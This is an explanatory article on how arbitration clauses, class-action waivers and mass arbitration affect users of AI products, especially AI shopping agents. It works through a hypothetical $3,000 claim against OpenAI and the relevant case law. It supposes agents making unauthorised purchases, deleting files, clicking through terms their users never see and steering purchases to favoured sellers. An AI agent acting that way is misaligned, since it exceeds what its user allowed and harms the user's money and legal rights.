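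Companies are safer when they require users to click to accept their terms. Users in Pennsylvania sued Cleo AI, which runs a financial services app, after signing up through a 2019 screen with a "Continue" button. The screen linked to the terms but did not explain which action would accept them, and the judge held that it did not bind anyone. In 2025, during the lawsuit, two of the plaintiffs clicked "I agree" on an update that named "a binding arbitration clause and a waiver of class action rights", as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania in *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026). That click covered past disputes too, so the court paused their claims pending arbitration. A third plaintiff, who had seen only the old screen, could continue in court, though Cleo has appealed.

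A company can also lose its arbitration clause by reserving too much freedom to change its terms. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, decided in August 2026, tenants had ticked a box accepting the terms of a rent payment website. Two of three judges on the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, still refused arbitration. The company could rewrite the terms at any time without notice, and visiting the site counted as accepting the latest version. Because the company could escape anything it had promised, the arbitration clause was unenforceable under Maryland law.

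This is a risk for the many AI providers, including SpaceXSI, whose terms allow changes without meaningful notice. But *Trimble* applied Maryland law, and other states may be more lenient.

Amazon also treats continued use as acceptance of its terms. PPC Land reported that on 14 August 2026 Amazon brought back binding arbitration and a class-action waiver for consumers, without requiring them to acknowledge the change. If an AI agent does the shopping on an Amazon account, the agent may be the only one continuing to use it.

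### What an opt-out window is worth

Some companies that require arbitration let users opt out. The 2016 terms of Niantic, which made the game Pokémon Go, had an exception for people who opted out, as quoted in a New York Supreme Court ruling, and OpenAI allows 30 days to opt out. The user's consent still has to come from the sign-up click, but offering an opt-out can help the company defend the clause in court. US courts can refuse to enforce a term that is both unfairly imposed and harsh, under a doctrine called unconscionability, and a user who could have declined the clause has a weaker claim that the company imposed it.

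Opting out of arbitration is valuable to users because it preserves their right to go to court over future losses. But they have to learn about the option from terms that most people don't read, and decide before anything has gone wrong. If someone opens a ChatGPT account in January and an agent deletes their files in June, the opt-out window will have closed in February, and a later change to the terms would not reopen it for the original clause. Users who opt out are still bound by the liability cap and the other clauses.

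### When an AI agent accepts a shop's terms

Users usually accept the AI provider's terms themselves, but an agent may accept a shop's terms for them. Geoffrey Fowler had an Instacart account, and had presumably accepted its terms, before Operator bought the eggs. An agent that finds a cheaper seller and checks out as a guest may click through terms that its user never sees.

An agent can accept terms without buying anything. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration* describes a claim by Harbor Freight, a tool retailer, that visitors accepted its terms, including an arbitration clause, even by clicking "Reject All Cookies". Agents that browse the web routinely dismiss cookie banners.

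Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that contracts made by software fall under E-SIGN, a US federal statute, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts independently, without review by an individual, which arguably covers today's AI agents. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent, and two agents can do so even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the resulting terms.

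This means a user can't escape a purchase merely because software made it. But section 14, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, leaves the contents of the contract to ordinary law, so it doesn't settle whether the shop's arbitration clause became part of the deal. Similarly, E-SIGN protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't specify when an action is attributable. New York's electronic signatures law doesn't mention electronic agents.

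Under Section 10 of UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly, return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page would be a typical case.

The rule fits badly when the user's own agent makes the mistake. The user made no error in dealing with the shop, and a confirmation page gave the agent a chance to correct the order, even if the agent clicked through it. The user would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, where it is usually harder to win.

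### What the law on human agents suggests

Under traditional agency law, a person with authority to act for someone else can bind them to a contract within the limits of that authority. Mathews, Radke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegating to Machines* that AI systems don't fit the standard American definition of an agent, which requires a "person" with legal capacity. The British law firm Cripps takes the same view in *Artificial acceptance*. Courts may still borrow agency concepts for AI systems. A user who tells an AI agent to buy something gives it *actual authority* to do so. A shop might also rely on *apparent authority* if it reasonably believed the agent had permission because the order came through the user's account.

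A recent California case raised the question of whether a human agent's clicks can bind his organization to arbitration. Michael Marcus, the chief financial officer of Consumer Advocacy Group, bought seaweed snacks, canned sardines and other goods on Walmart's website, clicking "Place Order" each time. The website said that buyers who clicked the button accepted Walmart's terms, including arbitration. The group then sued Walmart for selling products without the chemical warnings that California requires, and Walmart asked for arbitration.

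The California Court of Appeal refused, as Murphy (2026) recounts in *How Powerful Is One Click of a Mouse?*. Nobody disputed that Marcus was acting for the group, but the group was suing on behalf of the state, which receives 75% of any penalties. Marcus was not the state's agent, so the clicks could not bind the state. The court left open the possibility that they bound the group itself.

Someone whose AI agent shops for them is more like the group than the state, since the agent acts on their instructions and they get the goods. The case therefore does little to help them, but it does help people the agent was not acting for, such as someone later hurt by a product the agent ordered for a neighbour.

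Even with human agents, whether accepting terms binds the person they represent can depend on the facts. In *Knapke v. PeopleConnect*, a lawyer accepted a website's terms while investigating a client's claim against the company. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for both sides to gather evidence about the lawyer's authority, without deciding whether the client was bound. This account comes from *Ninth Circuit Rules in Favor of Client PeopleConnect*, by PeopleConnect's law firm, Jenner & Block.

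No US court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI agent's click binds its user to a shop's terms. In March 2026, Mathews and colleagues listed this as an open question, described such a click as "not automatically invalid" but a "litigation magnet", and predicted that the first cases would test arbitration clauses.

The closest ruling so far concerns website access. In the same month, a federal judge barred Perplexity's browser agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, holding that the customer's permission was not enough if Amazon objected. Perplexity appealed. A shop that forbids agents this way would find it awkward to argue later that an agent's click validly accepted its terms. UETA also applies only if both sides agreed to deal electronically, and a shop that bans agents has arguably not agreed to deal with them.

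### Should the agent's click bind the user?

The case for binding the user starts with UETA, whose introductory note says that the actions of electronic agents "bind the user of the machine". The drafters thought of software as a tool without a will of its own, like a stockroom computer that reorders goods when supplies run low. The shop can also argue that binding the user is fair, because it showed everyone the same page and may not have known that software was clicking. If delegation cancelled the terms, a customer could keep the goods and escape every clause by sending an agent. And a person with authority to buy something normally has authority to accept the usual conditions of sale, which now often include arbitration.

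The argument against binding users to terms their agents accept is that a user who asks an agent to buy groceries has said nothing about giving up the right to sue. The official commentary to UETA finds the necessary human intention in the "programming and use" of the machine, but different people program and use an AI agent. Proskauer notes that their intentions may differ, as when a developer steers purchases towards a preferred shop.

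Courts are usually reluctant to strike out online terms because the customer could have read them and went ahead anyway. That reasoning weakens when the customer never saw the page because an agent accepted the terms, as the lawyer Nilesh Patel argues in *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026). But unconscionability also requires a harsh term, and an agent's acceptance doesn't make a clause harsher, so the argument will help most where the clause is already extreme.

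Agents might also undermine the protection that Skaggs and Rose received. A person can miss gray text at the bottom of a black page, but software that processes the page's code picks it up as easily as the headline. Under traditional agency law, what an agent knows usually counts as known to the person it acts for. If courts applied that rule to AI, a notice too faint to bind a human customer could bind one who sent an agent. Courts need not apply the rule, because an AI system is not a legal agent. They also have a good reason not to, since the test exists to make companies tell people what they are agreeing to, and a person doesn't learn the terms from an agent that reads them but doesn't pass them on.

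A court will probably treat a purchase as binding when the agent did what the user asked. Whether the arbitration clause also binds the user is much less certain, particularly at a shop where the user had no account. Patel expects judges to apply familiar doctrine rather than invent special rules for AI.

### Asking the human first

Several lawyers propose building agents so that the question rarely arises. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by the law firm Fenwick, suggests that an agent should pause and show its user the terms before accepting them. Failing that, it could log the terms it accepts and show them to the user afterwards. A log can't undo a purchase, but it could alert the user to an opt-out window that is still open. Fenwick mainly wants to keep shops from blocking the agents or suing their developers.

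Mathews and colleagues ask whether some steps should always need a human, including accepting an arbitration clause, waiving legal rights and taking on financial commitments. They also ask whether developers should train agents never to accept terms of service. Such an agent would be of limited use for shopping, since it would have to stop at almost every checkout.

Mathews and colleagues acknowledge that people who get too many approval requests approve everything without reading. Patel therefore recommends asking for confirmation only at high-risk points and saving a copy of the exact terms in force at the time. This seems more workable, although someone still has to decide whether losing the right to sue over a small purchase, such as a carton of eggs, counts as high-risk.

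Confirmation also protects the companies. Mathews and colleagues describe it as legal evidence, and a user who taps "approve" beside a clear summary of an arbitration clause has done much the same as ticking a box. The user then knows about the clause but is more firmly bound by it, and confirmation does not make a harsh clause fairer. In *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, the law professor Nancy Kim focuses instead on the content of the terms, proposing to separate those that protect a company's property from those that reduce the user's existing rights. Companies could still set rules for how people use their products, but could not escape liability through fine print.

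International bodies have concentrated on who answers for the agent's actions. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under the Model Law, an automated system's action counts as that of the person who uses the system to carry it out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party can't rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, this person could not reasonably have expected. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model rules, also treats a digital assistant's actions as the consumer's by default, and adds protections for the consumer. Neither body's rules have legal force unless legislators adopt them.

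Proskauer imagines a customer who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and whose agent orders 101 two-packs. Under the UNCITRAL rule, a shop that should have realised no household wanted 202 boxes could not insist on the sale. The order's arbitration clause would probably still apply, because shops have every reason to expect customers to accept such clauses without reading them.

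## How a single claim goes through arbitration

After a user agrees to a provider's terms, the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) governs any arbitration clause in them. Congress passed the act in 1925, when judges often refused to enforce merchants' agreements to arbitrate. The Supreme Court has since applied it to consumer contracts and to cases in state courts. Under OpenAI's terms, the FAA governs the arbitration section, so it would apply to a claim by a ChatGPT user whose agent spent $3,000 on the wrong thing.

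### What the Federal Arbitration Act requires

Section 2 of the FAA makes a written agreement to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" unless there is a ground that would defeat any contract, such as fraud, duress or unconscionability. States cannot create obstacles that apply only to arbitration. Montana required notice of an arbitration clause to appear in underlined capitals on a contract's first page. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in *Doctor's Associates v. Casarotto* (1996) because Montana did not require the same of contracts in general. A state that required a similar warning on the sign-up pages of AI products would face the same problem.

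If a user bound by a valid arbitration clause sues anyway, the company can ask the judge to compel arbitration, and the lawsuit stops while the arbitrator hears the case. Courts will not correct an arbitrator's ordinary mistakes of law or fact afterwards. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a judge cancel an award only for corruption or fraud, evident bias, serious misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or a decision that goes beyond the arbitrator's powers. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the parties cannot add grounds by contract. In a 2013 case, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an arbitrator's reading of a contract holds "however good, bad, or ugly". The same limits apply when the company loses.

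### Who rules on the clause itself

Some companies add a *delegation clause*, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is valid. In *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), Antonio Jackson sued his employer for race discrimination and argued that the arbitration agreement was unconscionable. The agreement left that question to the arbitrator. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a judge could consider only an objection aimed specifically at the delegation clause. Jackson had objected to the agreement as a whole, so the arbitrator would rule on its fairness.

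A company may not need to write a delegation clause. Most federal appeals courts accept that adopting an arbitration organisation's rules is enough if those rules give the arbitrator the same power. The health insurer Elevance Health (2025) made this argument in a court brief, relying on a 2021 ruling by the federal appeals court in Boston.

OpenAI uses National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), a private company based in New York State. NAM's *Comprehensive Dispute Resolution Rules and Procedures* (2025) allow the arbitrator to rule on the "validity, existence, formation, or scope" of the agreement. OpenAI's terms adopt these rules but leave "any Dispute about enforceability" to the state and federal courts of San Francisco. A ChatGPT user who thinks the arbitration clause is unfair can therefore take that question to a judge, which Jackson could not do. The terms don't define "enforceability".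 The word most naturally refers to the arbitration terms, but a user could argue that a judge should also rule on clauses such as the liability cap.

Judges also normally decide whether the user agreed to the terms. That question is likely to arise in a proposed class action that a ChatGPT user filed against OpenAI on 5 May 2026, accusing it of letting third parties collect users' searches. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* points out that the notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page is easy to miss, since a user can type and send a message without looking there. If the terms bind the user, the dispute goes to individual, confidential arbitration.

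OpenAI has invoked its arbitration clause in court. Consumers and businesses sued OpenAI and Mixpanel, an analytics company, over a November 2025 cyberattack on Mixpanel that allegedly affected OpenAI accounts. OpenAI asked the court to compel individual arbitration, and the plaintiffs dropped the case before responding, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

Even a user who persuades a judge to refuse arbitration may wait a long time for the case to move. The Federal Arbitration Act lets the company appeal the refusal immediately, and the Supreme Court held five to four in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) that the trial court must pause the lawsuit until the appeal is over. Abraham Bielski had sued Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, for failing to replace money a fraudster had taken from a customer account. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, would have let trial judges decide case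 by case whether to pause.

Users have no matching right and usually have to finish the arbitration before they can appeal a judge's decision to send them there. Cleo AI has appealed, so the plaintiff who signed up on its old screen and has so far avoided arbitration could still wait months or years for the lawsuit to resume.

### A $3,000 claim against OpenAI

Suppose a user asks a ChatGPT agent to find hotels for a family holiday, but the agent pays for a non-refundable $3,000 package. The hotel and the card company both refuse a refund. The user first sends OpenAI a notice through the web form on its *Informal Dispute Resolutions* page, stating which product the complaint concerns and what kind of dispute it is.

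The notice starts a 60-day period in which the two sides try to settle and the legal deadline for bringing a claim is paused. Either side can ask for an individual settlement conference during that time, and both have agreed to attend if the other asks. The form also mentions opting out of arbitration, but the 30-day window for that has probably closed.

If the talks fail, the user completes a form called a demand for arbitration. According to NAM's *Consumer Arbitration Resources*, the user must send a copy to the company by certified mail, courier or messenger unless the contract allows email. NAM then needs the demand, proof of delivery, a copy of the contract and the filing fee. Its case managers can explain the procedure but can't advise on the merits of the claim.

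OpenAI has 30 days to respond once NAM opens the case. For a case with a hearing, NAM sends both sides the same list of at least five possible arbitrators. Each side may strike two names and rank the others, and NAM appoints one of the remaining candidates. OpenAI requires a single arbitrator who is either a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California.

The arbitrator usually holds a planning call and sets deadlines for exchanging documents. The user has the conversation with the agent and the hotel's confirmation, while OpenAI has the logs, the test results and any complaints from other users about the same failure. The arbitrator can order OpenAI to hand these over, but NAM requires the cost to be proportionate to the claim. An arbitrator is unlikely to order a search of engineering records for a $3,000 claim, so the user may be able to prove what the agent did but not that OpenAI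 knew it might do so.

The hearing takes place by video if possible. Each side presents its evidence and any witnesses, much as in a trial without a jury, though the rules of evidence are looser. The arbitrator may decide the case without a hearing if a legal point settles it. OpenAI could argue, for instance, that its service terms make users responsible for their agents' purchases.

The arbitrator aims to issue a written award within 30 days of closing the case. NAM (2021) requires the arbitrator to give reasons and allows any remedy a court could grant. But OpenAI's liability cap, if the arbitrator applied it, would limit the award to $240 for someone who had paid $20 a month for a year. A losing user can appeal within NAM only if OpenAI agrees. If OpenAI lost and did not pay, the user would have to ask a court to enforce the award.

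If both sides use all the time they have, the process takes at least five months from the first notice, not counting the exchange of documents.

### The fees and who pays them

NAM's fees for a consumer case between two parties are in NAM's *Consumer Fee Schedule* (2026), in force since 1 July:

| Fee | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | $225 | The side that files, here the user |
| Administration | $385 | OpenAI |
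| Case management | $1,400 | OpenAI |
| Hearing | $495 | OpenAI |
| Arbitrator's time | $650 an hour | OpenAI |

OpenAI's terms don't mention the filing fee, so under NAM's default the user pays it unless state law shifts it to the company. The arbitrator can order the losing side to reimburse the winner's costs. OpenAI has promised not to seek its legal fees in arbitration unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous, which removes much of the risk of filing one.

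The fees could lead OpenAI to settle. If the arbitrator spent five hours on preparation, the hearing and the decision, OpenAI would owe NAM $5,530, not counting its own lawyers' fees. Refunding the $3,000 package would cost less. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) observes that companies often adopt arbitration clauses to avoid class actions and punitive damages without considering such costs. It suggests settling may make more sense for claims of $5,000 or $10,000. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a smaller claim, but only if the company expects the user to file.

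Some companies default on their fees, according to NCLC. The user can then return to court and argue that the company has given up its right to arbitrate. Under the California law that NAM cites in its payment terms, a company has 30 days to pay an invoice, and NAM can't extend the deadline unless both sides agree.

These fees apply to consumers, meaning people who use a service for personal, family or household purposes. A freelancer whose agent wasted $3,000 on work software might not be covered, and NAM alone decides who qualifies.

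### The small-claims exception

The user can avoid all of this by suing in small claims court, because OpenAI's terms exempt individual small claims from arbitration and the 60-day talks. In California, an individual can claim up to $12,500 there, and filing a $3,000 claim costs $50. A judge decides the case at a public hearing, instead of a private arbitrator, and lawyers generally can't appear. A plaintiff who loses can't appeal, but a defendant who loses can ask for a new hearing.

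Small claims court is probably the better choice for a user who lives near San Francisco. The terms are an obstacle for other users because they send claims outside the arbitration section exclusively to San Francisco courts. Read literally, this includes small claims, so OpenAI could object to a case filed in Ohio. The liability cap also applies in small claims court.

### How consumers fare in arbitration

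No published data isolates disputes over AI agents, so the best guide is how consumers have done in other disputes. Most of the figures come from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that handles far more consumer cases than most of its competitors. AAA's *Consumer Arbitration* lists a maximum consumer fee of $225. The business must pay the arbitrator, so users' costs are similar to those at NAM.

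The best-known study is the CFPB's *Arbitration Study* (2015), which Congress ordered after the financial crisis. The agency examined 1,060 disputes over financial products that people or companies filed with the AAA in 2010 and 2011. Arbitrators decided 341 of them. Consumers won relief on their own claims in 32 cases and had debts reduced in another 46, according to a CFPB fact sheet. ABA Journal's *Will consumer agency ban mandatory arbitration in consumer contracts?* reports that the relief totaled $172,433 and the debt reductions $189,107. Companies won $2.8 million, mostly for disputed debts.

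Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) compared these results with the study's figures for class actions, whose settlements totalled $2.7 billion over five years and made at least 160 million consumers eligible for relief. The class action total covers a longer period and includes lawyers' fees and non-cash relief, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but those differences are too small to explain the gap.

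The agency found only about 25 claims a year for $1,000 or less. It later used the study to support a rule against class-action waivers in financial contracts, but Congress overturned the rule in November 2017, before companies had to comply.

Consumers have done better in the AAA's more recent figures. From October 2017 to September 2022, 2,389 individual consumer cases reached an award, and arbitrators gave the consumer money in 705 of them, or 30%. The average award was $57,507.

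Averages mean little here because a few very large awards dominate them. AAA's *2023 Consumer Infographic* (2024) reports an average award of $138,307 but a median of $6,253. One award of $15.6 million made up 60% of all the money consumers won that year. Of the 9,532 cases closed, 51% settled and 13% reached an award. Dividing the total consumers won by the average award suggests that they won money in about 190 cases, or 2% of those closed. Settlements may have brought consumers more money than awards did, but their terms are private.

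Arbitration's defenders emphasise speed, cost and win rates. Their main source is the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which commissioned the research firm ndp analytics to compare arbitration with court. The comparison covered 24,629 cases from two arbitration organisations, the AAA and JAMS, and 76,615 federal court cases, excluding class actions. Consumers brought and won 44% of the consumer arbitrations that ended in an award between January 2014 and June 2020. In an update covering 2014 to 2021, the Institute for Legal Reform (2022) found that winning consumers waited an average of 321 days in arbitration and 439 days in court.

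For a $3,000 claim over a mistaken purchase, the alternative to arbitration is small claims court, where hearings usually take place within a few months. Arbitration does seem to be faster than federal court. AAA's *2024 Consumer Dispute Resolution Infographic* (2025) contrasts a median of 8.5 months to an award with 31.6 months to a federal trial. But federal court is the wrong comparison for a claim this size, because federal judges usually can't hear an individual contract dispute under state law unless more than $75,000 is at stake.

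Cost is a better argument for arbitration. Consumers paid no fees in 5,856 of the cases the AAA closed in 2023, more than half of them. But the CFPB found no sign that companies had passed any savings from arbitration clauses on to consumers through lower prices.

The win rates are hard to interpret because the cases that reach an award are not typical. The AAA acknowledges that these usually include cases the company expects to win. Companies that settle strong claims early leave weaker ones for the arbitrator, which makes consumers look less successful than they are. But people with weak or small claims may never file, which would make consumers look more successful. The data can't show which effect is larger.

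Critics can calculate a very low win rate from similar records. The American Association for Justice (2019), which represents trial lawyers, counted 131 cases in which consumers won money, or 2.2%. That percentage implies a total of about 6,000 cases, far too many for all of them to have reached an award. Dividing by all cases counts settlements as consumer losses, whereas the Chamber's method excludes them. The trial lawyers' group also accuses the AAA of distorting its public records by deleting cases based on when they were filed rather than when they closed.

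Consumers and companies filed 8,459 single consumer cases with the AAA in 2024, about one for every 40,000 people in the United States. Some complaints never become cases because the company pays, as defenders of arbitration would hope. But the scarcity of small claims suggests that many people give up, particularly when the filing fee is several times the loss. Geoffrey Fowler would have had to pay $225 to file a claim over a $31.43 grocery bill. Claims are far more numerous when lawyers file for thousands of people at once. The AAA received 104,556 demands in mass filings in 2025, according to its *Mass Arbitration in Transition*.

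### What the public learns

Arbitration keeps most of the evidence about a failure out of public view. Under NAM's rules, filed documents remain private, and hearings are closed unless both sides agree or the arbitrator orders otherwise. Testimony is confidential, and neither side can normally use it in another case. OpenAI's terms do not forbid users from talking about what happened to them, so the user with the $3,000 holiday could still post about it online. But if OpenAI's records showed that the same fault had affected hundreds of people, that user might be the only outsider to see those records.

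California requires arbitration organisations to publish basic data on their consumer cases. In Judicate West's *Consumer Arbitration Disclosures* (2024), one entry, for a malpractice claim against the health company Kaiser, gives the filing date, the arbitrator's name, the $9,670 in fees and the number of Kaiser's previous cases (433), but not what allegedly went wrong. A researcher could use such data to count claims against an AI company, but not to tell whether a claim was about a wrong purchase or a deleted archive.

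An arbitrator's award also sets no precedent. If one arbitrator found that OpenAI had been careless in letting an agent buy something without confirmation, the next could decide the opposite and probably wouldn't know about the earlier decision. OpenAI would know about both, so its lawyers could learn which arguments worked and which arbitrators were sympathetic, while each new user would start without that knowledge.

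The Newman and Sawicki study argues that AI companies' terms are likely to slow the development of the law, because judges can only settle open questions if cases reach them. Courts have not yet decided basic questions about agents, such as when a purchase against instructions is the provider's fault. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for a few hundred dollars, but the tribunal published its reasons. Lawyers around the world now cite them in discussions of chatbots, whereas a private award would have helped only Moffatt.

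The loss to the public is smaller for minor claims than this example suggests. Most small claims judgments in the United States are never published and bind only the parties. The CFPB found that very few of the consumer lawsuits it studied went to trial. Larger lawsuits can inform the public even when they settle, because the complaint is normally a public record and documents from the company's files may become public before the case ends. That matters most for serious injuries. For example, one family alleged that the chatbot company Character.AI had harmed a child, and the company sought to move the dispute to arbitration.

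## Class-action waivers and mass arbitration

Arbitrating alone makes little sense for a user who has lost less than the $225 filing fee. A class action spreads the cost of one case over everyone affected, but the terms of about half of the AI products in the 2025 count ban class actions. After the Supreme Court upheld such bans, lawyers began filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, and companies rewrote their clauses to reduce what these mass filings cost them.

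### Why small claims need a group

Suppose an update to a shopping agent disables its confirmation step, and 100,000 users each lose $31.43, the amount Geoffrey Fowler lost. Proving the fault might cost, say, $300,000 for an engineer's report and several hundred hours of a lawyer's time. That cost is nearly the same for one user as for all of them. Nobody would spend it to recover $31.43, but together the users have lost $3,143,000, and a lawyer who took a third would earn about $1.05 million.

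Even without a waiver, some groups of users would be too small to attract a lawyer. A lawyer with an even chance of winning would need about 57,000 affected users for the expected fee to cover the $300,000. A fault that cost 5,000 people the price of Fowler's eggs each would probably never reach court.

Agents can produce unusually large groups of claimants, because a provider runs the same software for all its users and a bad update can reach them all on the same day. Claims are easiest to group when the fault doesn't depend on what the user typed, as with a missing confirmation step. Claims that an agent steered purchases towards a favoured seller are also among the easiest to group, because whether the provider had a deal with that seller is the same question for every buyer.

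Some statutes make individual claims worth bringing by setting the damages. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the user who sued OpenAI in May 2026 over ChatGPT searches relies partly on California's Invasion of Privacy Act, which allows $5,000 per violation, and estimates that the class has millions of members. A million such claims would total $5 billion. If the class-action waiver holds, OpenAI will face claims only from users who file their own.

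### The Supreme Court rulings

Until 2011, California law often protected consumers from class-action waivers. In *Discover Bank v. Superior Court* (2005), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce these waivers in standard consumer contracts where disputes would predictably involve small sums and customers accused the company of deliberately cheating large numbers of people. The law firm Benesch describes the result as more or less a general prohibition on class waivers.

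AT&T had put a class waiver in the arbitration clause of its phone contracts. Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed up for a phone advertised as free, and AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax on its retail value. They sued on behalf of a class, and the lower courts applied the California rule.

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that states may not use general contract defences, such as unconscionability, in a way that defeats the purpose of the FAA, which he took to be enforcing quick, informal arbitration between two parties. Class arbitration would be slower and more formal because it requires notice to absent members, a chance for them to be heard and a right to opt out. A company could also face an enormous award with almost no right of appeal. Scalia concluded that a state can't demand such a procedure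 "even if it is desirable for unrelated reasons".

AT&T's clause in *Concepcion* was generous, which helped the Supreme Court majority's case. AT&T paid the costs of any claim that wasn't frivolous, and a customer who won more than AT&T's last settlement offer would receive at least $7,500 and double lawyers' fees. The appeals court had noted that AT&T could avoid the $7,500 by paying $30.22 to anyone who filed. OpenAI's terms offer no such bonus, but courts have since applied *Concepcion* to much less generous clauses.

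Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that California treated class waivers the same way whether or not the contract required arbitration, so its rule did not single out arbitration. He also doubted that individual claims would replace class actions, quoting another judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

*American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) involved larger claims, brought under federal antitrust law. A restaurant and other merchants accused American Express of using its market power in charge cards to force them to accept its credit cards at high fees. The expert evidence needed to prove this would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, and no single merchant could have recovered more than $38,549. The merchants relied on earlier cases suggesting that an arbitration clause must not prevent people from effectively enforcing their federal rights.

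Scalia, writing for a 5–3 majority, read that exception narrowly. He said it would cover a clause that forbade a claim outright, and perhaps filing fees so high that nobody could start an arbitration, but not the cost of proving the claim. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, summed up the majority's answer to the restaurant as "Too darn bad". In her view, American Express had used the contract to escape the antitrust laws by blocking every way of sharing the cost of the evidence.

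The ruling would be a serious obstacle for a user who suspected an agent of steering purchases. Proving the steering would require similar expert work, and a judge would not strike down the class-action waiver merely because that work cost thousands of times what the user had lost.

### Thousands of claims at once

For several years after *Concepcion*, plaintiffs' lawyers saw no practical way to bring large numbers of small consumer claims, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Heckman v. Live Nation Entm't* (2024). They eventually found one in the arbitration clauses, in which companies had promised to arbitrate each dispute separately and pay most of the fees. Those fees are due before an arbitrator considers the merits.

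Requiring individual arbitration can become expensive for a company when many people file at once. The food delivery company DoorDash required its couriers to arbitrate individually at the American Arbitration Association (AAA), with a filing fee of $300 for the courier and $1,900 for DoorDash. In August and September 2019, the law firm Keller Lenkner filed 6,250 demands arguing that DoorDash had wrongly classified the couriers as contractors. The couriers paid over $1.2 million in fees. DoorDash owed nearly $12 million but refused to pay, citing deficiencies in the filings, so the AAA closed the cases.

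The couriers then asked a court to enforce DoorDash's arbitration clause. In February 2020, in *Abernathy v. DoorDash, Inc.*, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of them immediately. DoorDash had asked to put the cases on hold in favour of a class settlement in state court. Alsup called this "irony upon irony", because its contract barred the couriers from bringing class actions. According to the ABA Journal's *Amazon drops arbitration requirement after facing over 75,000 demands*, DoorDash paid nearly $10 million in arbitration fees before anyone decided the cases, and later settled with 35,000 drivers for $85 million, or about $2,400 each before lawyers' fees.

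Business groups see mass arbitration as a way to extract settlements regardless of merit. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Private Power Public Harm* (2025) describes marketing firms that help recruit claimants for a share of the proceeds. The institute is the lobbying arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, but the DoorDash case gives its complaint some support. Keller Lenkner could not adequately show that 869 of its 5,879 remaining clients had accepted the clause, so Alsup refused to send those clients to arbitration. Poor records don't make their claims false, though, and DoorDash had chosen the arbitration organisation whose fees it then refused to pay.

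The pressure mass arbitration puts on companies depends on whether anyone can force them to pay the arbitration fees. In a case against Twitter, the federal appeals court in New York held that arbitrators, not judges, should deal with unpaid fees, National Law Review reports. A company willing to hold out may therefore have less to fear in New York than in California, where it can lose the right to arbitrate if it misses the payment deadline.

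Amazon's case is closer to AI agents because it involved Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo devices. Around 75,000 users filed demands accusing Alexa of recording them without their consent. Lawyers involved estimated Amazon's filing fees at tens of millions of dollars. On 3 May 2021 Amazon removed its arbitration clause and told customers to sue in the courts of King County, Washington, which meant it could also face class actions.

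Amazon reinstated binding arbitration on 14 August 2026, five years after dropping it. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Reinstates Binding Arbitration, Bars Class-Action Lawsuits* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson calling arbitration "a fast, cost-effective way to resolve disputes". The new terms, which also cover Alexa, combine a class waiver with rules for mass filings, described in PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). The mass-filing rules apply when coordinated lawyers file at least 25 similar demands within six months. The arbitration organisation JAMS then groups the demands into batches, which must contain at least 500 demands once there are more than 2,500 in total. Each batch has one arbitrator and one set of fees, so 75,000 claims would now produce at most 150 sets of fees.

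Under Amazon's terms, an award in one customer's case also has no effect in another's. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in 2026 in an employment case described by CDF Labor Law (2026). Four workers had gone to arbitration, and two of them had persuaded their arbitrators that the employer's agreement was unconscionable. A trial judge let 255 more workers rely on those two wins, and the appeals court reversed. Users of an AI agent could therefore have to prove a point again even after other users had won on it repeatedly in arbitration.

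Not every company has returned to arbitration. MLB Advanced Media removed its arbitration clause in 2024. In March 2026, a New York judge refused to order it to arbitrate with 5,628 customers because the customers had not shown that the old clause still applied. Bloomberg Law's *MLB Beats Mass-Arbitration Effort by Video-Privacy Claimants* (2026) calls this a victory "for now", since the judge allowed some further evidence on that question. Google dropped its arbitration requirement for advertisers in some markets in July 2026, weeks after lawyers began a mass campaign on behalf of businesses that had bought its ads.

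### OpenAI's batch clause

OpenAI kept its arbitration clause and added a batching rule. The rule applies if at least 25 claimants with the same or similar lawyers file substantially similar demands within 90 days of each other. NAM then handles them in batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one set of fees and one hearing.

If 5,000 users filed over the same fault, there would be 100 batches. The previous section estimated that a single case would cost OpenAI $5,530, assuming five hours of the arbitrator's time. Applying the same rates to each batch gives these totals:

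| | 5,000 separate cases | 100 batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing fees paid by users | $1,125,000 | $22,500 |
| Filing fee per user | $225 | $4.50 |
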